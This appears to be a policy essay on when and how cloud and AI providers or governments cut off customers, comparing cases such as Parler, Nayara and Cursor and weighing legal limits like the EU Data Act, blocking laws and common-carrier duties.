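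Customers can also sign long contracts, or rely on the supplier's wish to keep its reputation and future business. But no contract covers everything. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart later developed a theory of ownership in which the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. In a hosted service, the provider owns the servers, and its terms leave a great deal open.

No provider in the main cases is known to have threatened a cutoff to get a higher price. OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX over Cursor comes closest, since it began with a notice of termination and ended with a new contract. But OpenAI may have had little leverage over Cursor. Hart (2026), in *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*, reported that Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI accounted for only 5% of the tool's AI traffic. Truell had a reason to play down the loss, but Cursor had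 other models to offer. In the other cases, the demands and conditions concerned the customer's conduct or ownership more than money.

### When a state controls the hub

States can apply pressure through companies they do not own. Farrell and Newman (2019) argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* that worldwide networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A new bank or website joins the hub most others already use, because that is cheaper and reaches more people, and each newcomer makes the hub more attractive. Many of these hubs are in the United States. A government with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

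A government can use a hub on its territory to put pressure on others only if it has laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compared finance and the internet on this point. In finance, the United States and its allies could both monitor the network and exclude others from it, partly through SWIFT, a Belgian-based system that carries payment messages between some 11,000 institutions. On the internet, the United States could monitor on a huge scale but had no institutions for cutting other countries off.

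Later events have weakened that second finding for hosted services. The article appeared in the summer of 2019, just as GitHub began to restrict users under existing US sanctions. The order against Fable and Mythos in June 2026 showed that export controls could serve the same purpose.

The theory fits some services better than others. Farrell and Newman expected little coercion in markets with many suppliers and no single point of control, such as oil. A bank gains nothing from another bank's use of Claude, so AI models lack the network effect that keeps banks on SWIFT. GitHub has a stronger network effect, since programmers want to be where their collaborators are. No AI company is a hub in quite this sense, but the American government has authority over several leading ones at once. A customer who can move easily from Anthropic to OpenAI is fairly safe from hold-up, but switching between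 them doesn't protect it from American government pressure. To escape both risks, it would need a model from another country or one that it runs itself.

The EU disrupted the email of Nayara, an Indian company, through an American provider, because that provider had a large European business to protect. Farrell and Newman did not expect this. They thought the EU's powers over finance were too fragmented for it to use them as Washington used its own.

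Farrell and Newman also predicted that states that become targets, or fear they will, would try to leave the network or build a substitute. After the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers, China began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman thought the greater danger to American power was that European allies would follow, since they are the most able to build alternatives.

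### Why European governments are leaving American software

Some European public bodies began moving away from Microsoft's office programs before the dispute over the International Criminal Court's email. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided in April 2024 to replace them on about 30,000 computers with LibreOffice, a free alternative. It cited control over its data and technology as well as cost. Austria's armed forces finished a similar change in 2025 that they had planned for years. They wanted to keep their documents off outside clouds and said they were not trying to save money.

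Fear of the US government was more visible in Denmark, which was quarrelling with President Trump over Greenland. Denmark's digital ministry announced in June 2025 that it would move staff to LibreOffice, and the minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, spoke of depending on too few suppliers. Copenhagen's city government cited cost, Microsoft's market power and the tension with the United States as reasons for a similar plan. The International Criminal Court's switch to openDesk is the clearest response to an actual loss of service, since its prosecutor had lost his account.

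Microsoft tried to reassure these customers in April 2025. Its president, Brad Smith, promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write this promise into contracts with European governments and the European Commission. Microsoft would also store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to keep services running if Microsoft had to stop providing them. These offers suggest that its customers were worried about more than price.

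The promise may offer less protection than it appears to. Microsoft promised to fight an order, but it might have to obey the order in the meantime. The Swiss copies could help for a while, but a partner would struggle to run a cloud for long without Microsoft's engineers and updates. The promise also doesn't address surveillance. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent.

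On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) attributes the cloud proposal to the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign providers. PYMNTS's *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Plan to Reduce Reliance on US Providers* (2026) places the plan in the context of growing geopolitical tensions. A statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *EU proposes cloud and chip laws* (2026) comes closest to mentioning a cutoff: "We cannot afford to depend on others" for technologies that keep hospitals running and energy grids stable.

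Other parts of the package look more like industrial policy. The Commission wants to close the gap with American and Chinese competitors and to double the EU's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. According to ABC News' *European Union launches tech sovereignty initiative* (2026), European leaders are pushing back against reliance on Asian companies as well as American ones. If their only concern were a cutoff ordered by Washington, backups and a second supplier could be enough.

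The act would sort cloud services for sensitive government work into four tiers. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reported that American companies could not meet the standards because of the CLOUD Act. This 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data from American providers, even when the providers store it abroad. The objection concerns surveillance, but the US government would also find it harder to shut down a European provider.

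*Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) argues against the proposal on behalf of CCIA, a trade group whose members include large American technology companies. Those companies would lose business to European providers under the act, so both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. Most of the critics are from outside the EU, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The act was still a proposal in November, when Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on lawmakers who wanted to reduce the dependence.

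SWIFT's history shows a risk of such projects. Banks in Europe and America created it in the 1970s partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by one New York bank. It was so successful that nearly every large bank came to depend on it, and governments could then use it for sanctions. European clouds would protect Europeans from the US government but leave a foreign customer like Nayara more exposed to the EU. Tech Times reported that the chip proposal would also give the EU emergency powers to override chipmakers' contracts. A chip buyer could therefore lose its supply because of an EU decision.

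### Why Microsoft and Meta want their staff to use less Claude

Large technology companies have also been reducing their use of a rival's model, but for different reasons. In October 2026, The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reported that Meta and Microsoft, two of Anthropic's biggest customers, were trying to cut their employees' use of Claude. Microsoft had expected to spend $1 billion on internal use of Claude this year but has since lowered that forecast by a third, according to Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*. A Microsoft spokesperson reportedly said the company was directing staff to its own GitHub Copilot, although engineers could still choose other models.

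The number of Meta employees using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 to 30,000. Meta cut about 10% of its workforce in the spring, but if those cuts fell evenly, they would account for only about 6,000 of the lost users. Most of the others probably moved to Meta's own tools. Meta still spent more than $105 million on Claude Code in 28 days, a rate of about $1.4 billion a year.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *消息称Meta和微软要求员工减少使用Claude，多用自家AI节省成本* (2026) gives cost savings as the purpose, and none of these reports mentions fear of a cutoff. Meta and Microsoft also have competing products to promote. They may have had the June shutdown in mind, but Microsoft still sells Claude to its cloud customers, which would be odd if its main worry were losing access to it.

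In this case the provider looks more like the owner of the printing press. IT之家 reported that, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, two customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, and most of its large customers have no long-term commitment and can reduce their spending at any time. Many investors assume the two are Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic can sell its computing power to others more easily than the owner can move a press, but a customer that supplies about an eighth of its revenue can still bargain hard.

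### Six questions to ask about a cutoff

Providers rarely admit to using a cutoff as leverage, so outsiders have to judge by what they can see. Six questions help them do this.

- **Did the decider publish the rule beforehand?** If so, it probably did not invent the rule for this customer. But a rule as broad as AWS's ban on "otherwise objectionable" content passes this test and protects hardly anyone.
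- **Has anyone shown a breach?** The provider's word is weaker evidence than an admission or a test that outsiders can repeat.
- **Did similar customers get the same treatment?** A provider that enforces a rule only against a competitor is probably more worried about the competitor than the rule.
- **Was the cutoff no wider than the harm?**
- **Did the customer get notice and a chance to appeal?** A real emergency can excuse the lack of notice, but not the lack of any review afterwards.
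- **Did the decider gain from it?** Nearly everyone gains something, if only less criticism, so a gain proves little alone. It is a reason to demand better evidence on the other questions.

In the table, the decider comes first in each row. For sanctions, the answers concern the provider's decision to apply them.

| Case | Rule published first? | Breach shown? | Like cases alike? | No wider than the harm? | Notice and appeal? | Gain for the decider? |
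|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, WikiLeaks (2010) | Yes | Only asserted | Unclear | No, whole site | None known | Less political pressure |
| Amazon, Parler (2021) | Yes, but broad | Yes, Parler did not deny it | Doubtful | No, whole network | One to two days; court only | Less legal and public risk |
| Cloudflare, Kiwi Farms (2022) | No, it had just argued the opposite | Threat to life cited | Unclear | No, whole forum | None known | Less public anger |
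| GitHub, sanctioned places (2019) | Yes, in law | None alleged | By location, with errors | No | No notice; appeal on location | Avoided penalties |
| Microsoft, Nayara (2025) | Yes, days before | None alleged | Unclear | Probably not | Neither, says Nayara | Avoided penalties |
| SAP, Nayara (2025) | Yes, days before | None alleged | Unclear | Partly, software kept running | Abrupt; court only | Avoided penalties |
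| Microsoft or the court itself, ICC prosecutor (2025) | Yes, in a US order | None alleged | Yes, by sanctions list | Yes, one person | Talks with the court | Avoided penalties |
| Anthropic, Windsurf (2025) | No | None alleged | No, other tools kept access | No harm alleged | Under a week; no appeal known | Denied a rival supply |
| Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) | Yes | Alleged and disputed | Unclear | Unclear | None known | Hindered a rival |
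| Anthropic, Chinese-owned firms (2025) | Only as it took effect | Ownership was enough | On paper | No, toymakers too | No notice; account appeals | Hindered rivals, lost sales |
| OpenAI, Cursor (2026) | In a private contract | By its owner's other firms | Unclear | Doubtful | 76 days; talks | New contract terms |
| US government, Fable and Mythos (2026) | No | Disputed | No, by Anthropic's tests | No, all foreigners | Hours; court only | Promises of cooperation |
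| Microsoft, Israeli unit (2025) | Yes | In part | Unclear | Yes, some services | Weeks of press reports | Reputation, at some cost |
| OpenAI, FoloToy (2025) | Yes | Yes, by outside testers | Unclear | Mostly | None known | Less bad publicity |
| Pentagon, Anthropic (2026) | Law disputed | No sabotage shown | Doubtful | No | Three-day ultimatum; courts | Sought contract terms |

The Pentagon row differs from the rest because the customer was cutting off its provider. The sanctions rows also differ, because the customers had broken none of the provider's rules and the political pressure was open. The EU listed Nayara, for example, to reduce Russia's oil income. The companies were applying that pressure on a government's behalf, so if they deserve criticism, it is for going further than the law required.

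Another test is what the targeted company had to do to avoid or reverse the cutoff. FoloToy had to make its toy safer, which would end the harm that OpenAI complained of. Windsurf could have kept its access only by calling off its sale, which makes that cutoff the clearest case of commercial pressure. Anthropic had to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude. The Pentagon was entitled to choose a supplier without such limits, and one appeals court accepted its security argument. But the Pentagon's attempt to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic looks like punishment for refusing.

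Parler's case is harder to judge. Amazon acted abruptly, in a week of intense public anger, after tolerating the same problem for weeks. But it also gave up a paying customer and asked for nothing except better moderation. Amazon was probably protecting itself more than pressing Parler for anything. In the WikiLeaks case, Amazon was more likely the one under pressure, from a senator's office, although it denied that this was why it cut WikiLeaks off.

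Whether OpenAI put commercial pressure on Cursor depends on a contract that isn't public. If OpenAI got only stronger protections against copying, it used the threat of a cutoff to end the harm it had complained of, but if it also got a better price, it used the threat as commercial pressure too. Too little is public to judge Anthropic's cutoff of OpenAI either.

There is good evidence both for and against reading the June 2026 order as political pressure. Officials were worried about a specific jailbreak, and they restored Fable after Anthropic blocked that jailbreak, which suggests that the concern was real. But the order applied to every foreigner, and Anthropic's promises to the government went well beyond fixing one flaw. Whatever officials intended in June, by July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, was using the episode to press other companies to join the voluntary testing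 system.

Safety and self-interest can lead to the same decision. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies may keep Claude from some military users, and it also hinders competitors. A mixed motive doesn't make such a rule wrong, and a company is more likely to enforce a rule that also suits its business. Enforcement that hurts the provider's business is better evidence of principle. Microsoft's action against the Israeli unit is an example, although Microsoft kept the rest of the contract.

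The motive for a cutoff may hardly matter to a foreign bank choosing an AI model, because the bank could lose access in an evening whether officials feared hackers or wanted a concession. If it chooses an open-weight model to avoid that risk, nobody will be able to withdraw the model later, even for a good reason.

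## What limits the power to cut off a customer?

A bank that could lose access to its AI model in an evening has some legal protection, especially in the European Union. But most existing rules help customers switch providers, and few stop a provider from cutting off a customer.

### The right to leave a cloud provider

The EU's Data Act, which took effect on September 12, 2025, makes it easier for customers to move to another cloud. According to the act's text on EUR-Lex, providers can require no more than two months' notice before a customer starts to move. A transition of up to 30 days follows, during which the provider must help with the move and keep the service running. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data, so the whole process can take about four months.

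If technical reasons prevent the provider from completing the transition in 30 days, it must tell the customer within 14 working days and may take up to seven months. The customer can extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks appropriate. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for the move. They do not have to hand over their trade secrets, so a company that built its product on its cloud provider's own database can take its records but not the database software.

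The Act protects customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based. It covers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources that can quickly grow or shrink, according to Mishcon de Reya's *EU Data Act*. Orrick's *The Updated EU Data Act FAQs* (2025) says this can include software that customers use online. As Constantin noted, nobody has ruled on whether the Act covers an AI model accessed through an API. A customer could argue that each request draws on a shared pool of computers. The provider could reply that it sells answers and that the customer has no control over the machines.

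### When the provider is the one leaving

Constantin was largely right that the switching rules do not protect a customer whose provider leaves. The customer has to start the switching process, and the rules do not limit the provider's right to end the contract.

A customer that has received notice might still use the rules to gain time. The European Commission (2025) drafted model clauses that keep the contract in force until the customer has finished moving, even if the provider gave notice first. They apply even when the provider could end the contract over a change of ownership, which was OpenAI's reason for ending Cursor's. Suppose Cursor had been a French company with these clauses in its contract. If it had sent its own notice on August 28, 2026, the day it heard from OpenAI, two months' notice and a 30-day transition would have lasted until November 27, 15 days longer than OpenAI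 offered.

The clauses are only a recommendation. Their explanatory notes also say that the contract's ordinary rules on suspension still apply during a move, so a provider could take the customer offline without terminating the contract. Pinsent Masons' *EU Data Act*, which discusses an earlier draft, says a customer whose move fails could complain to a regulator or ask a civil court for an injunction.

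Article 13 of the Act comes closer to protecting customers from being cut off. It presumes that a contract term is unfair if the term lets the company that imposed it end the contract at "unreasonably short notice" without serious grounds. A court must consider how easily the other company could switch and how much money it would lose. The same presumption applies to a term that stops a company from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable time after the contract ends. AWS's standard agreement might be presumed unfair on this point, because it gives customers no right to retrieve their data after a termination for cause or at a government's request.

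However, Article 13 covers only the parts of a contract that concern making data available, according to the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Unfair contractual terms related to data access and use between enterprises*. A court might therefore treat an ordinary termination clause as outside the rule, even though a cloud customer loses access to its data when the contract ends. The provider can also rebut the presumption, according to *Unfair contractual terms* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

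The customer must also have tried to negotiate the term and failed. A business that only clicked "accept" gets no protection, so it should at least email the provider to ask for a better clause. The rule doesn't apply to contracts from before September 12, 2025, until September 2027, and BCLP's *Key implications for cloud service providers* says that even then it covers only those that are open-ended or run until at least January 2034.

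The rules may also change. The Data Act is among the laws the Commission proposed to amend in November 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). EU governments agreed on their position in October 2026 and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

### Businesses on online platforms

A 2019 EU regulation, also on EUR-Lex, gives businesses that sell through online marketplaces much clearer rights. A marketplace must give a seller written reasons by the time a suspension starts, and must normally give 30 days' notice before dropping a seller completely. The reasons must include the specific facts and any outside complaint behind the decision. The seller can contest the decision through a free complaints process, and the marketplace must name mediators it is willing to use.

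The 30 days do not apply if the law requires faster action, if national law recognises an imperative reason, or if the seller has repeatedly broken the rules. In the last case, the seller may not receive reasons either.

This regulation covers only services through which businesses in the EU offer goods or services to consumers there, so it excludes cloud hosting and AI APIs. A French game maker has these rights in Apple's app store but not when it rents servers from AWS. An AI company that let other businesses sell to consumers inside its chatbot might have to follow the rules for that part of its service. The Commission's 2025 proposal would eventually repeal the regulation.

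The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires web hosts to give reasons when they suspend a customer over content that is illegal or breaks their terms, and to explain how the customer can contest the decision. But the Act sets no notice period, and hosts that are not also online platforms do not have to run an internal appeals process. AWS's email to Parler, which gave reasons and a day or two of warning, might well have met these requirements had the Act applied.

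### What a court can do in a week

A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side. An order issued that way normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Parler, however, waited ten days for a decision, and the judge ruled against it.

Parler lost mainly because its contract let AWS suspend it at once. A customer that has accepted such a clause has to show that the provider's stated reason is false, that the provider acted in bad faith, or that a law overrides the clause. Judges are also more reluctant to order a company to restore a service than to order it to leave things as they are. A customer therefore has a better chance if it sues during the notice period, but Parler and Nayara had almost no notice.

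A clause limiting a provider's liability can help a customer get an injunction against a cutoff. In *AB v CD* (2014), a company was trying to end another firm's licence to market an internet trading platform. Their contract limited damages and excluded lost profits. The English Court of Appeal held that such limits can be a reason to grant an injunction, because damages would not cover the real loss. The customer still needs a plausible claim that the cutoff was wrongful.

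Courts can also require fairer procedures. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down some of Facebook's terms because they did not commit the company to warning users before blocking their accounts, giving reasons and letting them reply. That ruling could help a customer whose provider is taking time to judge its conduct, but it would help little against a government order that takes effect the same evening.

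### A duty to serve everyone

Some critics of large technology companies want a stronger rule that would treat them as common carriers. A common carrier, such as a railway or telephone company, must serve anyone who pays and follows reasonable conditions. In April 2021, Justice Clarence Thomas of the US Supreme Court suggested that legislatures might be able to treat some digital platforms this way.

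The case, *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute*, was about Trump blocking critics on Twitter while he was president. Lower courts had treated the replies to his posts as a government forum, but Thomas found this odd because Twitter could delete the whole account at any time. He argued that a few companies controlled a great deal of online speech, and that the law had long limited when railways and telegraph companies could turn customers away. The case was already moot because Trump had left office. No other justice joined Thomas's opinion, and it was not binding.

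The main legal objection is that a social network expresses itself by choosing and ranking posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about laws in Texas and Florida, the Supreme Court's majority accepted this argument for feeds such as Facebook's. The objection is weaker for AWS, since few people assume a website expresses its host's opinion. But common carriers traditionally offer to serve everybody, whereas AWS sets rules on content. AWS also has many competitors, although six of them turned Parler down.

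Of all the limits discussed here, a common-carrier duty would have helped Parler most, because AWS could not have dropped it over lawful but offensive posts. But a carrier may refuse dangerous goods, and AWS would have argued that posts inciting violence were equivalent. The duty would probably have required OpenAI to supply Astra to Cursor. It would not have helped Nayara, because carriers must also obey sanctions.

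The duty fits advanced AI models poorly. A railway can inspect a crate for explosives before loading it, but an AI company may need to see weeks of requests to work out that a customer is preparing a cyberattack or training a rival model. If the company had to prove its suspicion before refusing service, it would often act too late to prevent the harm.

### Laws against obeying foreign sanctions

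Blocking laws such as the EU's 1996 statute target cases like Nayara's. One dispute under the EU statute began in 2018, when Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under US sanctions. The bank had paid its bills, but Telekom's parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States.

The European Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may normally end such a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the listed American sanctions, it must prove that it had another motive. If it fails, a national court can declare the termination void, unless this would cause the company disproportionate losses. The burden of proof matters to customers because usually only the provider knows why it acted.

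If such a law against European sanctions had been in force in India in July 2025, Nayara would have had a stronger claim against Microsoft's Indian subsidiary. But the law could not have protected Microsoft's staff in Ireland from prosecution, and Microsoft might have preferred an Indian fine to a European one. Providers might also charge more in countries with such laws, or sell less there.

A blocking law would not slow a provider enforcing its own safety rules, but it could slow a foreign government's safety order if legislators put that order on the list. The Data Act has a related rule that requires providers to try to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when that would conflict with European law. The rule covers an American order to hand over a file but not an order to switch off the server that holds it.

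### Gas suppliers and banks

Energy suppliers can disconnect customers too, but the law treats unpaid bills differently from safety risks. In Britain, a supplier must demand payment and give notice before it disconnects a home over an unpaid bill. During the winter, it may not disconnect pensioners who live alone. It needs the occupant's consent or a magistrate's warrant to enter the home, except in an emergency, so an engineer who finds a gas leak can cut off the supply at once.

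In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Memphis Light, Gas & Water v. Craft* (1978) that a public utility must tell customers how to dispute a bill and give them a chance to do so before it cuts them off. The city's utility had sent a family two sets of bills because their house had once been a duplex, and had disconnected them five times.

These rules work well partly because most disconnections are over unpaid bills, and a meter reading is easy to check. Energy suppliers also have no reason to care how a customer uses the energy. Cloud and AI contracts, by contrast, often cover unpaid bills and dangerous use in the same suspension clause.

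Banks are more like cloud providers because they judge customers' conduct and fear regulators. In 2023 the private bank Coutts closed the account of the British politician Nigel Farage. The press first reported that he no longer had enough money there, but he obtained an internal file showing that staff had also discussed his political views. For contracts made since April 28, 2026, British banks and payment firms must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation when they close an account.

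The new rule has exceptions, including for suspected serious crime. Money-laundering law can also make it illegal to tip off a customer about an investigation. Customers suspected of the most serious offences may therefore get the least explanation, even when the suspicion is wrong. Explaining a ban creates a similar problem for AI companies, because a hacker who learns which pattern of requests led to his detection can change it.

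### What better procedures would change

Parler, Nayara and Cursor all knew roughly why they were losing service, so published reasons alone would have changed little for them. Published reasons are more useful to whoever reviews the decision later, because the provider cannot easily change its explanation once it is public.

An independent appeal would have to be quick. The Data Act's dispute bodies have up to 90 days to decide, which is longer than Parler's five weeks offline, Nayara's eight days or Cursor's 76 days' notice. Cloud customers can use them only for disputes over switching, and the bodies' decisions bind only companies that agreed beforehand to be bound.

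Quick appeals also take a lot of labor. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day. If an independent reviewer spent half an hour on each, nearly 140 people would have to work every day of the week. Fast appeals are more realistic for business customers whose shutdown would also hurt other people.

Of these reforms, a guaranteed period to retrieve data would burden providers the least. It would have helped Nayara, whose old messages were on Microsoft's servers, and the users GitHub cut off in 2019. Governments would have to write an exception for data retrieval into their sanctions, because providers might otherwise fear that returning files counted as helping a sanctioned company. Parler would have gained less, because AWS had already promised by email to preserve its data and Parler had nowhere else to run its service.

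Safety researchers may have to break a model's rules to test it, and so risk being suspended or sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to do either to people who conduct this research in good faith. Independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies. Without that check, hackers could claim to be researchers, and competitors could present their product research as safety testing.

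The table supposes that each limit had applied to the three customers, wherever they were based.

| Limit | Parler | Nayara | Cursor | Delay to an urgent safety cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU switching rights | No, AWS could still suspend it | No, Microsoft could still suspend it | About 15 more days | None if the provider may suspend |
| 30 days' notice, with the marketplace exceptions | Perhaps a month to find a host | Only if EU law did not bind Microsoft | No, it had 76 days | Up to 30 days if no exception applies |
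| Common-carrier duty | Probably, for lawful posts | No | Yes, perhaps including Astra | Possibly weeks |
| Blocking law | No | Possibly | No | None for the provider's own rules |
| Published reasons | No | No | No | Very little |
| Appeal decided in a week | Perhaps, once it moderated better | Hardly, service returned in eight days | No, unless it covered new models | None if service stays off meanwhile |
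| Guaranteed data retrieval | Very little | Yes, for old messages | No | Very little |
| Protected research access | No | No | No | Some, if an abuser gets approved |

### Acting first and justifying it later

The gas rules suggest how the law could protect customers without slowing an urgent cutoff. A provider could suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believed that continuing service would soon cause serious harm. It would have to preserve the customer's data and, within a day, explain the danger to the customer and an independent reviewer. The suspension would end after seven days unless the reviewer extended it. For an unpaid bill, an old breach or a change of ownership, the provider would have to give 30 days' notice.

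Under this rule, AWS could still have suspended Parler on January 10, 2021. A reviewer would have had to decide by January 17, three days before the inauguration, and would probably have extended the suspension because Parler's new moderation system was not ready. By mid-February, AWS would have found it much harder to show the danger it had cited. It would then have had to restore the service or give 30 days' notice. Parler might have been offline for about as long as it was, but it would have had a way to regain service and more time to find another host.

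Under the rule, OpenAI could still have left Cursor, since it gave far more than 30 days' notice. Nayara's email posed no immediate danger, so Microsoft could not have used the emergency exception. Microsoft's difficulty was the sanctions law, and only the EU could have solved that in advance, for example by giving providers a short period to wind down their services lawfully. The rule would also have to bind governments to cover a case like the Fable shutdown. The reviewer there would have needed access to secret evidence and the power to overrule the officials who ordered the shutdown.

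The penalty for a mistaken suspension would need to be set carefully, because it could discourage justified suspensions. Suppose an AI company believes there is a 20% chance that attackers have taken over a customer's account and will do $10 million of damage to other people. Suspending the account would cost the customer $500,000. The company should suspend it, because the expected damage is $2 million. But if the company had to compensate the customer whenever the suspicion proved wrong, it would expect to pay 80% of $500,000, or $400,000, to prevent damage that would mostly fall on others, so it might decide to wait.

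Under today's contracts, a provider pays almost nothing for a wrongful suspension. A better rule would make it pay the customer's full loss only if it acted in bad faith or if no reasonable company would have seen an emergency. An honest and reasonable mistake would still cost the provider little, but it would owe the full loss if it called an ordinary dispute an emergency to avoid the notice period.
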